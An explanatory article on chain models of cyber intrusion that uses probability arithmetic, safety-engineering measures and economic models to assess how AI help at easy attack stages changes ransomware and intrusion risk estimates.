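# Chain models of cyber intrusion: when does AI help at the easy stages change the outcome?

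## How does a chain model describe an intrusion?

A chain model describes a cyber intrusion as an ordered series of stages, called the attack chain, all of which the attacker must complete to reach a goal. The stages might be getting into a company's network, gaining administrator privileges there, and copying out the customer records. Security teams have organised their defences around such chains since the early 2010s. More recently, AI risk researchers have assigned a probability to each stage and multiplied the probabilities to estimate how much AI adds to the danger.

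Because of that multiplication, the product hardly changes when AI helps a lot at a stage attackers already found easy but little at the stage that usually stops them. Whether the real danger also hardly changes depends on how well the chain describes real attacks.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The best-known chain comes from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, which divides an engagement into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and speaks of a chain because a deficiency at any one step interrupts the whole. Their version for intrusions has seven stages:

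1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching targets.
2. Weaponization: preparing the malicious payload.
3. Delivery: getting the payload to the target.
4. Exploitation: making it run, through a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: leaving something behind that keeps the access open.
6. Command and control: opening a channel through which to direct the compromised machine.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, typically stealing data.

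Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders facing well-funded groups that return repeatedly. They wanted a defender to ask what tools could detect or block the attacker at each stage, and to spend money on the stages that had none. They did not assign probabilities to the stages.

MITRE ATT&CK, the other common vocabulary, also began as a tool for defenders. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started it in 2013 for an internal project on detecting intruders who had already broken in. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe it in *MITRE ATT&CK* as a knowledge base of what attackers have done in real incidents, and warn against treating it as a checklist. It organises these actions by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

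The first public release of ATT&CK, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By 2025, when researchers built the main AI risk models on it, it had 14 tactics: Reconnaissance, Resource Development (acquiring tools and infrastructure), Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code), Persistence (keeping a foothold), Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery (learning the layout of the network), Lateral Movement (going from machine to machine), Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration (getting data out) and Impact (damaging or disrupting systems). MITRE has since split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so there are now 15 (April *Updates*, 2026). The October *Updates* (2026) list 227 techniques under these tactics.

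The kill chain's stages have a fixed order, but ATT&CK's tactics do not. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that a single intrusion may not include all of the tactics. A researcher who wants to turn ATT&CK into a chain and multiply the stage probabilities must therefore choose which tactics to include and how to link them.

### The product rule

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, each on one company. In 200 of them the attacker gets in. In 100 of those 200 the attacker then gains administrator privileges, and in 90 of those 100 the attacker gets the data out. The three stage probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product, 0.09, is the success per attempt, which is the chance that one attack on one target completes every stage.

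In general, for stages s1, s2, s3 and so on,

P(success) = P(s1) × P(s2 given s1) × P(s3 given s1 and s2) × …

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, calculated only over the attacks that passed all the earlier stages. This form of the rule holds for any set of events, whether or not they are independent.

Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the wrong answer. Counted over all 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting in is 0.2, the chance of gaining privileges is 0.1, and the chance of stealing data is 0.09. The last two figures already include the 800 attempts that never got in. Multiplying all three gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0018, which is fifty times lower than the correct 0.09, partly because it counts the difficulty of getting in three times.

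Multiplying unconditional probabilities is safe only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for nuclear safety analysts, illustrates the mistake with two cards drawn from a deck without replacement. The chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of at least one king is the same. Multiplying them gives 0.022 as the chance of drawing an ace and a king, but the correct figure is 0.012, because drawing an ace leaves only one card that could be a king. In an intrusion the error may well run the other way, because a careless defender makes several stages easy at once. A product of averages taken over all defenders would then be too low.

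### AND, OR and CHOICE

A stage often includes several methods, and the chance of passing it depends on how they combine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine risk models led by the research organisation SaferAI, uses three rules for combining them. We can illustrate the rules with two techniques that work with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and, for simplicity, are independent.

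- **AND**: the attacker needs both. The chance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, lower than for either technique alone.
- **OR**: either one is enough, and the attacker can try both in the same attack. The attacker fails only if both fail, so the chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, higher than for either alone.
- **CHOICE**: either one is enough, but the attacker can try only one. The chance is 0.5 for an attacker who picks the better technique, 0.4 for one who picks the worse, and 0.45 for one who tosses a coin.

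A chain is a row of stages under AND. The other two rules bring in alternatives, and an attack tree can show both the stages and the alternatives. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described attack trees for a wide readership in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal is at the root, and the ways of reaching it are on the branches. A thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for someone to install it badly, and these are OR branches. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both that the owner says it aloud and that the thief is listening, so these two conditions are under AND. An analyst can then give each leaf a value and work upwards. The value may be a probability of success, but Schneier's main worked example uses money. With costs, an AND node adds up its branches and an OR node takes the cheapest one, so the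 OR node is in effect a CHOICE by an attacker who wants to spend as little as possible.

Such trees are older than computer security. In 1953 the statistics director at the Hanford plutonium reactors, which General Electric ran for the US government, proposed estimating each event in the "chain of events" that leads to a disaster and combining the results. The company gave up on realistic figures within eight months, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The nuclear industry later adopted fault trees, which engineers had used in the Minuteman missile programme. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full-scope use of such methods on nuclear plants.

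A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. An event tree runs forwards, from an initiating event such as a broken pipe through the response of each safety system. The attack chain resembles a single path through an event tree. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the likelihood of an outcome as the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the sequences that follow. A cyber risk model likewise ends by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds.

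In the nuclear precedent, sound logic also did not make up for thin data on accidents that had never happened. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the 1975 study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. Modellers of intrusions face a further difficulty, because attackers, unlike pipes, look for another way in when defenders reinforce a weak point.

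### What the chain leaves out

To turn an intrusion into a product, modellers have to simplify, and Murray and colleagues are open about how they did it.

Chain models treat every stage as pass or fail, so they have to count partial success, such as mapping half of a network or stealing a third of the files, as one or the other.

A stage can also occur more than once in an attack. An intruder may move between machines many times, and the second move is often easier than the first because the same method works again. If the first move succeeds with probability 0.6 and the second, given the first, with probability 0.9, the chance that both succeed is 0.54. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for one combined probability per tactic, covering all its uses within the attack. This reduces the number of questions, but the experts must combine the probabilities in their heads.

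An analyst can take two stages of an intrusion in either order and get the same probability that both happen, provided that the conditional estimates match the order. The probability of gaining privileges given entry is a different quantity from the probability of entry given privileges. Errors arise when an expert has one order in mind and the modeller has another.

A pure AND chain cannot represent an optional tactic, one that improves the attacker's odds but isn't strictly needed. Including the tactic as a required link makes the product too low, while leaving it out means its benefit has to be counted in another stage's probability. Murray and colleagues exclude a tactic when failing at it would not clearly make the attack fail. They also set Reconnaissance and Resource Development at 100 per cent in some models, reasoning that an attack without them never starts. Complete failure at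 either stage then reduces the number of attempts, and the quality of the preparation affects the probabilities of later stages. In those models, any benefit from AI help with reconnaissance therefore has to be counted in the number of attempts or the probabilities of later stages, because the reconnaissance factor is already at its maximum.

### Uplift, baseline and bottleneck

Uplift is the change in a quantity when an attacker has access to AI, compared with the same attacker without it. Expressed as a ratio, an uplift of 2 in success per attempt doubles the chance of success, for example from 0.09 to 0.18. Writers differ over which quantities to consider. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) separates "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift",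 which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Murray and colleagues distinguish gains in the chance of success, in the volume of attacks, and in the size and defences of the targets within reach.

The baseline is the estimate for attackers who have no useful AI help. In the baseline world that Murray and colleagues assume, any available AI would fail even the easiest of the benchmark tasks they use to measure capability. They drew most of their baseline statistics from the years before attackers widely adopted AI. Those conditions are becoming less common. MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK, for example, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its catalogue of campaigns. Estimates of what attackers would manage without AI will increasingly have to be reconstructed.

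The bottleneck is the stage that most limits the attacker. In the three-stage example, it is getting in if we measure by probability. Rodriguez and colleagues instead measure the time, effort and knowledge a stage requires and how hard it is to do at scale, which may give a different bottleneck.

An attacker has to pass every stage of the chain, so a defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of them. As Hutchins and colleagues put it, "just one mitigation breaks the chain". Their evidence is a series of three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The third relied on a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders had known about. But the attackers had reused infrastructure and tools from the earlier attempts, which the defenders recognised, and the defenders stopped the attack at delivery. The attack failed despite a large improvement at one stage. Where a stage can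 be passed by alternative techniques, the defender has to block all of them to break the chain there. In the OR example, blocking only the better of the two techniques lowers the chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.4.

For the attacker, the same structure suggests that AI help at an easy stage is harmless. If AI made stealing the data, the easiest stage in the example, certain to succeed, the chance of success per attempt would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10, an uplift of about 1.1. Doubling the chance of getting in would double the overall chance of success. Following this reasoning, Murray and colleagues do not break a tactic down into techniques when its success rate is already very high, because the extra detail would hardly change the result, and Rodriguez and colleagues aim their tests of AI systems at bottlenecks.

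The argument about easy stages differs from the one about blocked stages, though both follow from the same product. A defender who blocks a stage completely sets its factor to zero, so no improvement at another stage can help the attacker. At an easy stage the factor is already close to one, so the attacker can gain little by improving there, even when every other stage is open. The attackers of March 2009 had improved exploitation, which is seldom easy, and failed because they were blocked at delivery. Since the stage they improved was not an easy one, their failure is good evidence about blocked stages but no evidence about easy ones.

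## When does help at an easy stage leave success per attempt unchanged?

AI help at an easy stage hardly ever leaves success per attempt exactly unchanged. When success per attempt is the product of the stage probabilities, this happens only if that stage is already certain to succeed or some other stage is certain to fail. Otherwise success per attempt rises, but usually by very little, which is the reason for discounting non-bottleneck uplift (AI help at a stage other than the one that most limits the attacker). Several small gains can still multiply into a large one.

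### Headroom

If AI help multiplies the probability p of passing one stage by 1.05 and leaves the other stage probabilities unchanged, the success per attempt, P, also rises by a factor of 1.05. This is true of any stage, so a proportional improvement of 5 per cent helps the attacker as much at the easiest stage as at the hardest.

A stage's probability of success, p, cannot exceed 1, so help at that stage can multiply the success probability of the whole attempt, P, by at most 1/p. This limit is the stage's headroom. A stage with p = 0.95 has a headroom of about 1.05, so even perfect help there would raise P by only about 5 per cent, whereas perfect help at a stage with p = 0.1 would multiply P by ten.

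In absolute terms, adding an amount to p raises P by P/p times that amount, as long as the other stages stay fixed. This holds for large changes as well as small ones because P is linear in p. P/p is the product of all the other stage probabilities, so it is both the derivative of P with respect to p and the success per attempt that the attacker would have if the stage were certain to succeed.

In an invented chain of five stages, A to E, the probabilities of success are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0616, so about 6.2 per cent of attempts succeed.

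| Stage | Probability (p) | Headroom (1/p) | Derivative (P/p), also the success per attempt if the stage were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.065 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.068 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.077 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 0.616 |
| E | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.068 |

Whether help at C is as good as help at D depends on how we measure the amount of help, so people who disagree about easy stages may only be measuring help differently. If AI multiplies either probability by the same factor, P rises by the same amount. If it adds one percentage point to either, P rises eight times as much from the help at D as from the help at C. If it halves the failures at C, that stage's probability goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and P rises by an eighth. If it halves the failures at D, that stage's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.55 and P becomes five and a half times as large.

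Safety engineers have used both measures for decades. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* traces the derivative to Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969 to measure how much one event in a fault tree affects the chance of the accident at the top. The book also defines "risk achievement worth", the factor by which the chance of the accident would rise if one event were certain to happen. Davis, Denning, Saltos and other engineers developed this second measure for the NRC to identify the safety features most worth maintaining. In an attack chain, the "accident" is the attacker's success and each event is the passing of a stage, so risk achievement worth is the same as headroom.

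Haugen and Rausand note that Birnbaum's measure has a possible weakness because it ignores the event's own probability. Stage D's derivative would be 0.616 even if its probability were already 0.9, which would leave little to gain. An attacker's largest possible absolute gain at a stage is the derivative multiplied by one minus the stage's probability. This is 55 percentage points at D and 1.5 at C.

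A third measure from the same family, "risk reduction worth", divides the current chance of the accident by the chance that would remain if one event could never happen. It cannot distinguish between the stages of a pure chain, because blocking any one of them reduces P to zero.

### Four easy stages against one hard one

If AI perfects stages A, B, C and E but does nothing for D, success per attempt rises from 6.2 to 10 per cent. If AI instead leaves the easy stages alone and doubles the chance of success at D from 0.1 to 0.2, success per attempt rises to 12.3 per cent, even though the attacker still fails at D four times in five. The larger gain from a modest improvement at D is a fair argument for watching the bottleneck first.

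Small headroom at each easy stage is a poor reason to ignore the easy stages, because their gains multiply. Together the four easy stages gave an uplift of about 1.62 (1.05 × 1.11 × 1.25 × 1.11), although none had a headroom above 1.25. An analyst who looked at them one at a time might dismiss each one. The combined effect is larger in longer chains. Seven stages that each succeed with probability 0.9 have a joint headroom of 2.09, so perfecting all seven helps the attacker slightly more than doubling the success rate of the hardest stage. A chain drawn from ATT&CK can easily have that many stages.

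If AI does both, perfecting the easy stages and doubling D, success per attempt reaches 20 per cent. The uplift is 3.25, which is 1.62 × 2. Measured as a ratio, the easy-stage help contributes the same 1.62 whether or not D has improved. Measured in percentage points, it does not:

- With D at 0.1, perfecting the easy stages takes success from 6.2 to 10 per cent, a gain of 3.8 points.
- With D at 0.2, the same help takes it from 12.3 to 20 per cent, a gain of 7.7 points.
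- With D at 0.9, it takes it from 55 to 90 per cent, a gain of 35 points.

The help at the easy stages is the same in all three cases. So if an evaluator finds that AI raises an attack's success rate by only a few percentage points because D still stops most attempts, that increase will grow when D gets easier, even if the AI never improves further at the other four stages.

For the same reason, dividing an absolute gain between the stages requires an arbitrary choice. The two kinds of help together add 13.8 points, of which the easy stages account for 3.8 if counted first and 7.7 if counted last. A statement such as "only a quarter of the added risk comes from the easy stages" may depend entirely on the order of counting.

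### When the effect is exactly zero

Help at one stage changes P by the rise in that stage's success probability, p, multiplied by the product of the other stages' probabilities. P stays the same only if the help doesn't raise p or another stage has zero probability of success.

AI help can't raise success per attempt at a stage that is already certain to succeed. Few stages of a real intrusion are certain, but modellers sometimes set the probability to 100 per cent. Murray and colleagues do this for reconnaissance in some of their models. In some cases they also do it for Defense Evasion, or leave that stage out, to avoid double counting, because their probabilities for the other tactics already include getting past the defences. Any benefit from AI help at either stage then has to appear elsewhere in the model. A headroom of 1 in a published model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that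 attackers find the stage easy.

When the attacker is blocked at another stage, as at Lockheed Martin in March 2009, the product of the other stages' probabilities is zero. Success per attempt is then zero with or without the help, so the uplift is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This applies only if the probability is exactly zero. If D is 0.001, perfecting the four easy stages still raises success per attempt from 0.06 to 0.1 per cent, an uplift of 1.62. An expert who writes down 0 for a stage when the truth is "very unlikely" therefore removes every relative effect in the chain, including any large ones.

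Help at the easy stages can start to matter if the attacker gets past the stage that was blocked. Suppose D is at 0 and the attacker later finds a method that passes it half the time. Success per attempt then rises from 0 to 31 per cent if the easy stages are unchanged, or to 50 per cent if help has perfected them.

Help at an easy stage also leaves success per attempt unchanged when success depends only on the weakest stage, as when any attack that could pass the hardest stage would pass all the others too. The outcome is then not a product of fixed stage probabilities. If the five probabilities in the example are each counted over all attempts, success per attempt is the lowest of them, 10 per cent. Raising A, B, C and E to 100 per cent leaves it at 10 per cent, while doubling D raises it to 20 per cent. Anyone who claims that help at easy stages makes no difference at all is assuming this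 rule or something close to it, even if they also write down a product.

AI help can also leave success unchanged when a stage offers several techniques. Suppose again that two techniques work with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. An attacker who can try only one will pick the first, so AI that improves the second makes no difference until its probability exceeds 0.5. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.49 does help an attacker who can try both, but only a little, increasing the chance of passing the stage from 0.7 to 0.745.

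### Small effects and large ratios

Perfecting stage A alone raises success per attempt from 6.16 to 6.48 per cent, or about three more successes in every thousand attempts. A trial would need nearly 90,000 attempts with AI and as many without to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting so small an effect. A trial of ordinary size that finds no difference is therefore compatible with both a relative rise of 5 per cent and no rise at all, and telling the two apart requires an argument about how the stages combine.

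The opposite mistake is to treat a large ratio on a tiny base as a large gain. If novices succeed in 0.1 per cent of attempts and AI multiplies their chances by ten, they gain nine successes per thousand attempts. If a skilled group succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts and AI multiplies its chances by only 1.2, it gains eighty. The skilled group cannot show an uplift of ten, because the headrooms of all the stages in a chain multiply to 1/P, where P is the baseline chance that an attempt succeeds. That limit is 2.5 for the skilled group and 1,000 for the novices. Only attackers who usually fail can show high ratios, so a comparison of uplift between kinds of attacker should include their baseline success rates.

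### O-ring production

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) proposes a similar model for economic production, in which a mistake at any one of several tasks can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of kinds of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, expected output is proportional to the workers' qualities multiplied together, where a worker's quality is the average share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5 per cent chance of total ruin or a certain loss of 5 per cent of the value, so the model allows for partial success, unlike pass-or-fail attack chains. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

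The tasks in this model are complements, so a given improvement in one worker adds more to output when the other workers are better. Likewise, doubling D in the invented chain doubles the derivative at C from 0.077 to 0.154. Kremer works through the reverse case, in which halving the quality of all the workers in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 per cent. The return to quality in every other task also falls by 75 per cent, so the people who do those tasks have less reason to train. If attackers respond to incentives in the same way, a severe bottleneck discourages them from getting better at the other stages, and AI that relieves the bottleneck gives them a reason to improve at those stages.

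In Kremer's model, complementarity also leads people of similar skill to work together, because firms whose other workers are good will bid the most for one more good worker. Criminal groups that recruited this way would each be strong at nearly every stage or weak at nearly every stage, so multiplying stage success rates averaged over all groups could misstate the overall success rate.

Two of Kremer's remarks affect how to read headroom. First, the number of tasks depends partly on how the work is described. A waiter can count as doing one task with a quality of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Similarly, splitting a stage into smaller ones leaves the product of the success probabilities unchanged, but each smaller stage looks easier and has less headroom. Second, backups reverse the complementarity between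 tasks. When a second pilot can take over from the first, improving one of them is worth less the better the other is. The same is true of alternative techniques within a stage. A technique with a 0.4 chance of success seems to have a headroom of 2.5, but if the attacker can also fall back on one with a 0.5 chance, perfecting the first only raises the stage's chance of success from 0.7 to 1, a factor of 1.43.

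Later writers have applied the model to automation. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's argument that when machines make some steps of a process more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In the invented chain, perfecting the four easy stages raises the derivative at D from 0.62 to 1. A specialist who adds ten points at D then raises success per attempt by 10 points instead of about 6. So AI help at easy stages should make attackers willing to pay more for human skill at the hard one.

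Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker puts the freed time into the others and does them better. The first zero-effect condition, that the stage is already certain to succeed, therefore guarantees no effect only if the help changes nothing except that stage's probability. Suppose AI takes over a stage that the attacker already passed every time. That stage's probability cannot rise, but if the attacker uses the saved hours to raise D from 0.1 to 0.15, success per attempt in the example rises from 6.2 to 9.2 per cent.

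Gans and Goldfarb also criticise the common practice of scoring a job's exposure to AI by averaging over its tasks, because when the tasks are complements, such averages overstate how many workers machines will displace. An average over attack stages would also mislead, since adding five percentage points at stage A raises the average as much as adding them at stage D, but success per attempt rises to 6.5 per cent with the change at A and 9.2 per cent with the change at D.

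In some models of automation, doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another less readily than it would if output were the product of all the tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use such a model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They calculate that infinite productivity in all the tasks now done by software, about 2 per cent of the US economy, would raise output by only about 2 per cent, or less on their preferred assumptions. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise it by 18 per cent. If output were the product of all the tasks, both gains would be infinite.

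When an attack's chance of success is the product of its stage probabilities, help at an easy stage adds little only because a probability cannot exceed 1. These small numbers therefore don't support ignoring the easy stages. The cause is different in the economy that Jones and Tonetti describe, where output at one task can grow without limit while the other tasks still hold back total output. Their result would carry over to intrusions only if the outcome depended on the weakest stage more heavily than it does in a product, and that would have to be established from evidence about attacks, not economic data.

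The victim's business is also a chain. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damage to one link can be very costly, and gives hacking the financial system as an example. The same multiplication across links that keeps an attacker's success per attempt low may therefore raise the harm from each successful attempt.

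Multiplying the stages' probabilities also ignores their order, so moving D to the front or back of the invented chain leaves P at 6.2 per cent. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that position matters once costs are included. In their model, a firm can hand a run of adjacent steps to AI, and it may be worth including a step that people do better if that keeps the run unbroken. An attacker could make the same trade-off. Suppose AI runs all five stages and always passes A, B, C and E, but passes D only half as often as a person would. Success per attempt falls from 6.2 to 5 per cent, but the attacker may still be better off if each attempt costs much less than before.

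## Can help at an easy stage still produce more successful attacks?

Help at an easy stage can produce more successful attacks, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, because it can allow more attempts. The number of successes in a year is

successes per year = actors × attempts per actor × success per attempt.

Murray and colleagues think the most likely values for ransomware attacks on small companies without AI are 10 criminal groups of about ten people, 200 attempts per group and a 6.4 per cent success rate per attempt. That makes 128 successful attacks a year, where success means that the group steals and encrypts the data, whether or not the victim pays.

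The first two factors are counts, so unlike a probability, they can rise above 1. Reconnaissance always succeeds in this model, but someone in the group still has to read the scan results and decide which companies are worth attacking. Murray and colleagues list this work among the time-consuming steps, so a stage can limit how many attacks a group makes even if it never fails.

### Repeated attempts

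Some attackers, such as a spy agency trying to get into a particular ministry, need only one success. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability P, the chance that they all fail is (1 − P)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)^N.

| Tries (N) | Chance of at least one success if P = 0.1% | If P = 6.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 48% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
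| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

While the chance is still small, doubling the number of tries helps about as much as doubling P. When P is 6.4 per cent, going from 50 tries to 100 hardly matters to the spy agency, but a ransomware group that attacks a different company each time can expect 6.4 victims instead of 3.2.

Repeated attempts against one target are often far from independent. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that the many attempts of a worm or botnet typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they repeat the same technique. AI could make the attempts differ from one another. Lohn calculates that five independent attackers facing ten defences, each of which fails 43 per cent of the time, would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least one breach. By the same formula, increasing the number of defences to 27 would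 offset a rise to more than eight million attackers.

Attackers who learn from their failures do much better. If a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the attacker fails only about 13 times on average before getting through all ten defences, whereas independent tries would take about 4,600. The defender then has to rely on detecting the attempts. In Lohn's example, there are 15 defences, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. Even 100,000 attackers would together have less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving even one breach, provided that they don't share what they learn and the defender repairs everything after each detection.

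### How much labour an attempt takes

Murray and colleagues suppose that half of all attempts fail after one day of one person's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average attempt takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days. They do not divide these days among the stages, so we assume that the first day of every attempt is early-stage work and the rest is later-stage work.

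| Change | Average days per attempt | Extra attempts from the same labour |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the first day | 3.75 | 13% |
| Remove the first day | 3.25 | 31% |
| Halve all later work | 2.63 | 62% |

The table is an example of Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If early work takes a share f of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the number of attempts grows by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). Here f is 1/4.25, or about 24 per cent, so AI can increase the number of attempts by at most 31 per cent, however much it speeds up the first day's work.

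The first day is only a tenth of the work in a ten-day attack, but it makes up 24 per cent of the work across all attempts because so many end there. If 90 per cent of attempts failed on the first day, and the rest were split evenly between those lasting five days and those lasting ten, the first day would account for 61 per cent of the work, and halving that day's work would allow 43 per cent more attempts. Faster early work therefore helps attackers most when they usually fail early.

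A busy group may gain less from preventing early failures than from making them quicker. Suppose AI cuts the share of attempts that fail on the first day from 50 to 25 per cent, and that, as before, half of the remaining attempts take five days and half take ten. The success rate per attempt rises by half, but the average attempt now takes 5.9 days, so the group makes 28 per cent fewer attempts. Its successes per year rise by only about 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if AI instead halves the time the first day's work takes.

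These figures assume that anyone in the group can do any of the work. Suppose instead that one person does all the early work and five others do the rest, each working five days a week. The first person can start five attempts a week, and the others have time for 7.7. Doubling the speed of the early work raises the total from 5 to 7.7 attempts a week, or by 54 per cent. If two people do the early work and four do the rest, the later work limits the group to about six attempts a week. Faster early work then adds nothing unless the people it frees can help with the later stages.

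A shortage at a late stage seems to have limited online bank fraud in this way. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that criminals could steal plenty of passwords but lacked "mules", people who receive money from a victim's account and forward it in a form that banks cannot reverse. Extra passwords are of little use without mules to empty the accounts, so a small change in the number stolen would not change the amount of fraud. Their main evidence is that stolen credentials sold for a small fraction of the money in the accounts. Low prices alone don't prove a shortage of mules, since the same researchers had earlier attributed them to sellers who cheat buyers.

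Ransomware has no obvious equivalent of the mule. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, and Murray and colleagues put the fee for disguising its origin at only 1 to 3 per cent. Victims can still refuse to pay at a late stage of the attack. In cases that the consultancy S-RM recorded, 24 per cent of victims paid in 2025, up from 14 per cent in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Refusals reduce the average income per attack but don't cap the number of ransoms. If the payment rate holds steady, 13 per cent more successful attacks bring in 13 per cent more ransoms, whereas a fixed supply of mules would have prevented any gain.

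Labour may not limit a ransomware group either. With six of its ten members working on attacks, the group in the model has enough labour for about six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halve this, to about 150 a year, because they doubt that so small a group could manage six a week. If they are right, saving time on the first day won't help unless it also makes the attacks easier to manage.

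They settle on 200 attempts after comparing the 150 with two higher estimates. One of these, 400, is the number a group would need to collect one ransom a month if 10 per cent of attempts succeed and 30 per cent of victims pay. A group content with that income would attack less often if its odds improved.

Some of the experts consulted also wondered whether groups would want to make many more attacks, given the risk of drawing attention. The formula for repeated tries applies to arrests too. If each attack carried a 0.1 per cent chance of arrest, a group's chance of arrest within a year would be 18 per cent with 200 attacks and 33 per cent with 400.

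### New attackers

AI that makes the early stages easier may also attract people who would not otherwise try. Suppose ten novice groups join the ten already in the model, and each new group makes 200 attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt. The average success rate falls from 6.4 to 3.7 per cent, so an analyst who tracked only that rate would conclude that the danger had fallen, but total successes rise from 128 to 148.

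Several of the experts in the study by Murray and colleagues thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business was gaining acceptance from an established gang, so technical skill may not be what keeps most newcomers out. LockBit, once the most active gang, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work without a gang by reusing old ransomware code. The sceptics replied that victims take a threat seriously when they know the name of the gang behind it.

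When Murray and colleagues had language models stand in for experts, the most likely number of groups rose only from 10 to 12 with late-2025 AI, and attempts per group rose from 200 to about 215. Attempts per actor was not the factor that changed the risk most in any of their nine scenarios.

IBM (2026) counted 49 per cent more active ransomware groups in 2025 than in 2024, many of them small and short-lived, and attributes the growth to leaked tools as well as AI. But more groups need not mean more criminals, because members of a broken-up gang can regroup under several names. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68 after police disrupted LockBit in 2024.

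### Better preparation

Help with reconnaissance can also raise success per attempt by improving the odds at later stages. A group that chooses its targets better will meet weaker defences throughout the attack. In the small-company model, if better selection raises the chances of getting in, running malicious code, gaining privileges and moving between machines by a tenth each, success per attempt rises from 6.4 to 9.4 per cent. That is an uplift of 1.46, even though reconnaissance itself had no headroom.

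*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) treats target selection as a problem of picking out viable targets, which an attacker can both break into and profit from. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks, the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, in figures Herley cites. The attacker also needs many past victims to learn what a viable target looks like.

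AI could make such signs easier to find by reading public information about thousands of companies. Defenders can counter this by making viable targets rarer. Herley showed in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that as viable victims become rarer, the fraction of them worth attacking falls dramatically.

There is weak evidence that attackers are choosing targets better. Security Magazine (2026) reported research that found 22 per cent fewer attempts to guess passwords by brute force than a year earlier, but 389 per cent more ransomware victims. The researchers interpreted the fall in guessing as a sign of better-chosen targets. However, they also found 25 per cent more attempts to exploit software flaws, so attackers may have just changed methods. The rise in victims is also hard to reconcile with a figure from the security company Malwarebytes, which reported 8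 per cent more ransomware attacks in 2025 (TechCentral.ie, *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025*, 2026).

### Campaigns and single attacks

Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign from an attack. The campaign includes acquiring tools and scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. An attack begins when the group has selected one of those systems and tries to get in. One campaign can lead to many attacks, so the campaign's cost per attack falls as the number of attacks grows.

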